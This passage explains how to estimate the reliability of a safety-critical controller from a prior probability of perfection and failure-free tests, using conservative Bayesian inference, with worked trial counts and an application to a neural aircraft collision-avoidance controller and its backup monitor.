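A tester may have reasons to trust a controller before the first run, such as a proof about part of its behaviour or a good record with similar designs. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, express such trust as a probability of perfection, the chance that the software has no relevant faults at all. If that chance is b, the software gets through T uses without failure with probability

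b + (1 − b) × P(no failure in T uses, given that it is faulty).

The probability of no failure can never fall below b, the probability that the system is perfect, however large T is. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its life. A known failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight gives only a 70% chance that no flight fails, while a 90% chance of perfection gives at least a 90% chance.

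To combine this belief with test results, a Bayesian also needs a belief about how often the software fails if it isn't perfect, and that choice can determine how many runs are needed. Suppose there is an even chance that the controller is perfect, and otherwise every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then 18 failure-free runs are enough to conclude with 95% probability that p is at most 10⁻⁶. So few runs are enough because, under this prior, a faulty controller probably fails often, and a few runs would expose it.

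Conservative Bayesian inference removes that choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst conclusion. If the only stated belief is that p = 0 with probability b, the worst prior puts the remaining 1 − b just above the target ε. Such a controller is unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect. After N failure-free runs, the probability that p exceeds ε is then

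(1 − b)(1 − ε)^N ÷ (b + (1 − b)(1 − ε)^N).

Setting this to 0.05 gives

N ≈ (ln 19 − ln(b ÷ (1 − b))) ÷ ε.

| Initial probability of perfection (b) | Failure-free runs for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | None |

With an initial belief of 90%, the tester needs 750,000 runs, 2.25 million fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. The 95% is also a probability that this controller meets the target, not a confidence level.

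As in Littlewood and Strigini's example, most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief. The 750,000 runs raise that belief only from 90% to 95%, and someone who starts at 95% needs no test. If only a 50% belief is defensible, the same runs leave up to a 32% chance that the controller misses the target. A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the controller isn't perfect and the assessor stated no other belief.

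It is also hard to justify 90% confidence that a controller is perfect. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to past projects, this would take eight earlier controllers from the same process, all perfect, and an assessor can know only that they haven't failed so far. Bertolino and Strigini think such confidence is plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for specific faults that a formal proof excludes. Neural controllers are not simple, and most have no such proof. For VerticalCAS, strict perfection is also unlikely, because some sequence of random accelerations may cause a near miss whatever the network advises. The assessor would instead have to believe that p is far below the target, perhaps 10⁻⁸, which hardly changes the trial counts.

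The belief is easier to defend for a simple backup than for the network. Suppose the network is known to fail in one encounter in 100,000, and the assessor is 99% sure that the second channel, the monitor and backup, always rescues the aircraft and never causes a failure itself. The probability that both channels fail in the same encounter is then at most 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷. This multiplication doesn't require the channels' failures to be independent, because whether the second channel is perfect doesn't change from one encounter to the next. The 99% needs evidence, though, and Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting the statistics to support a claim of perfection, even where perfection was plausible.
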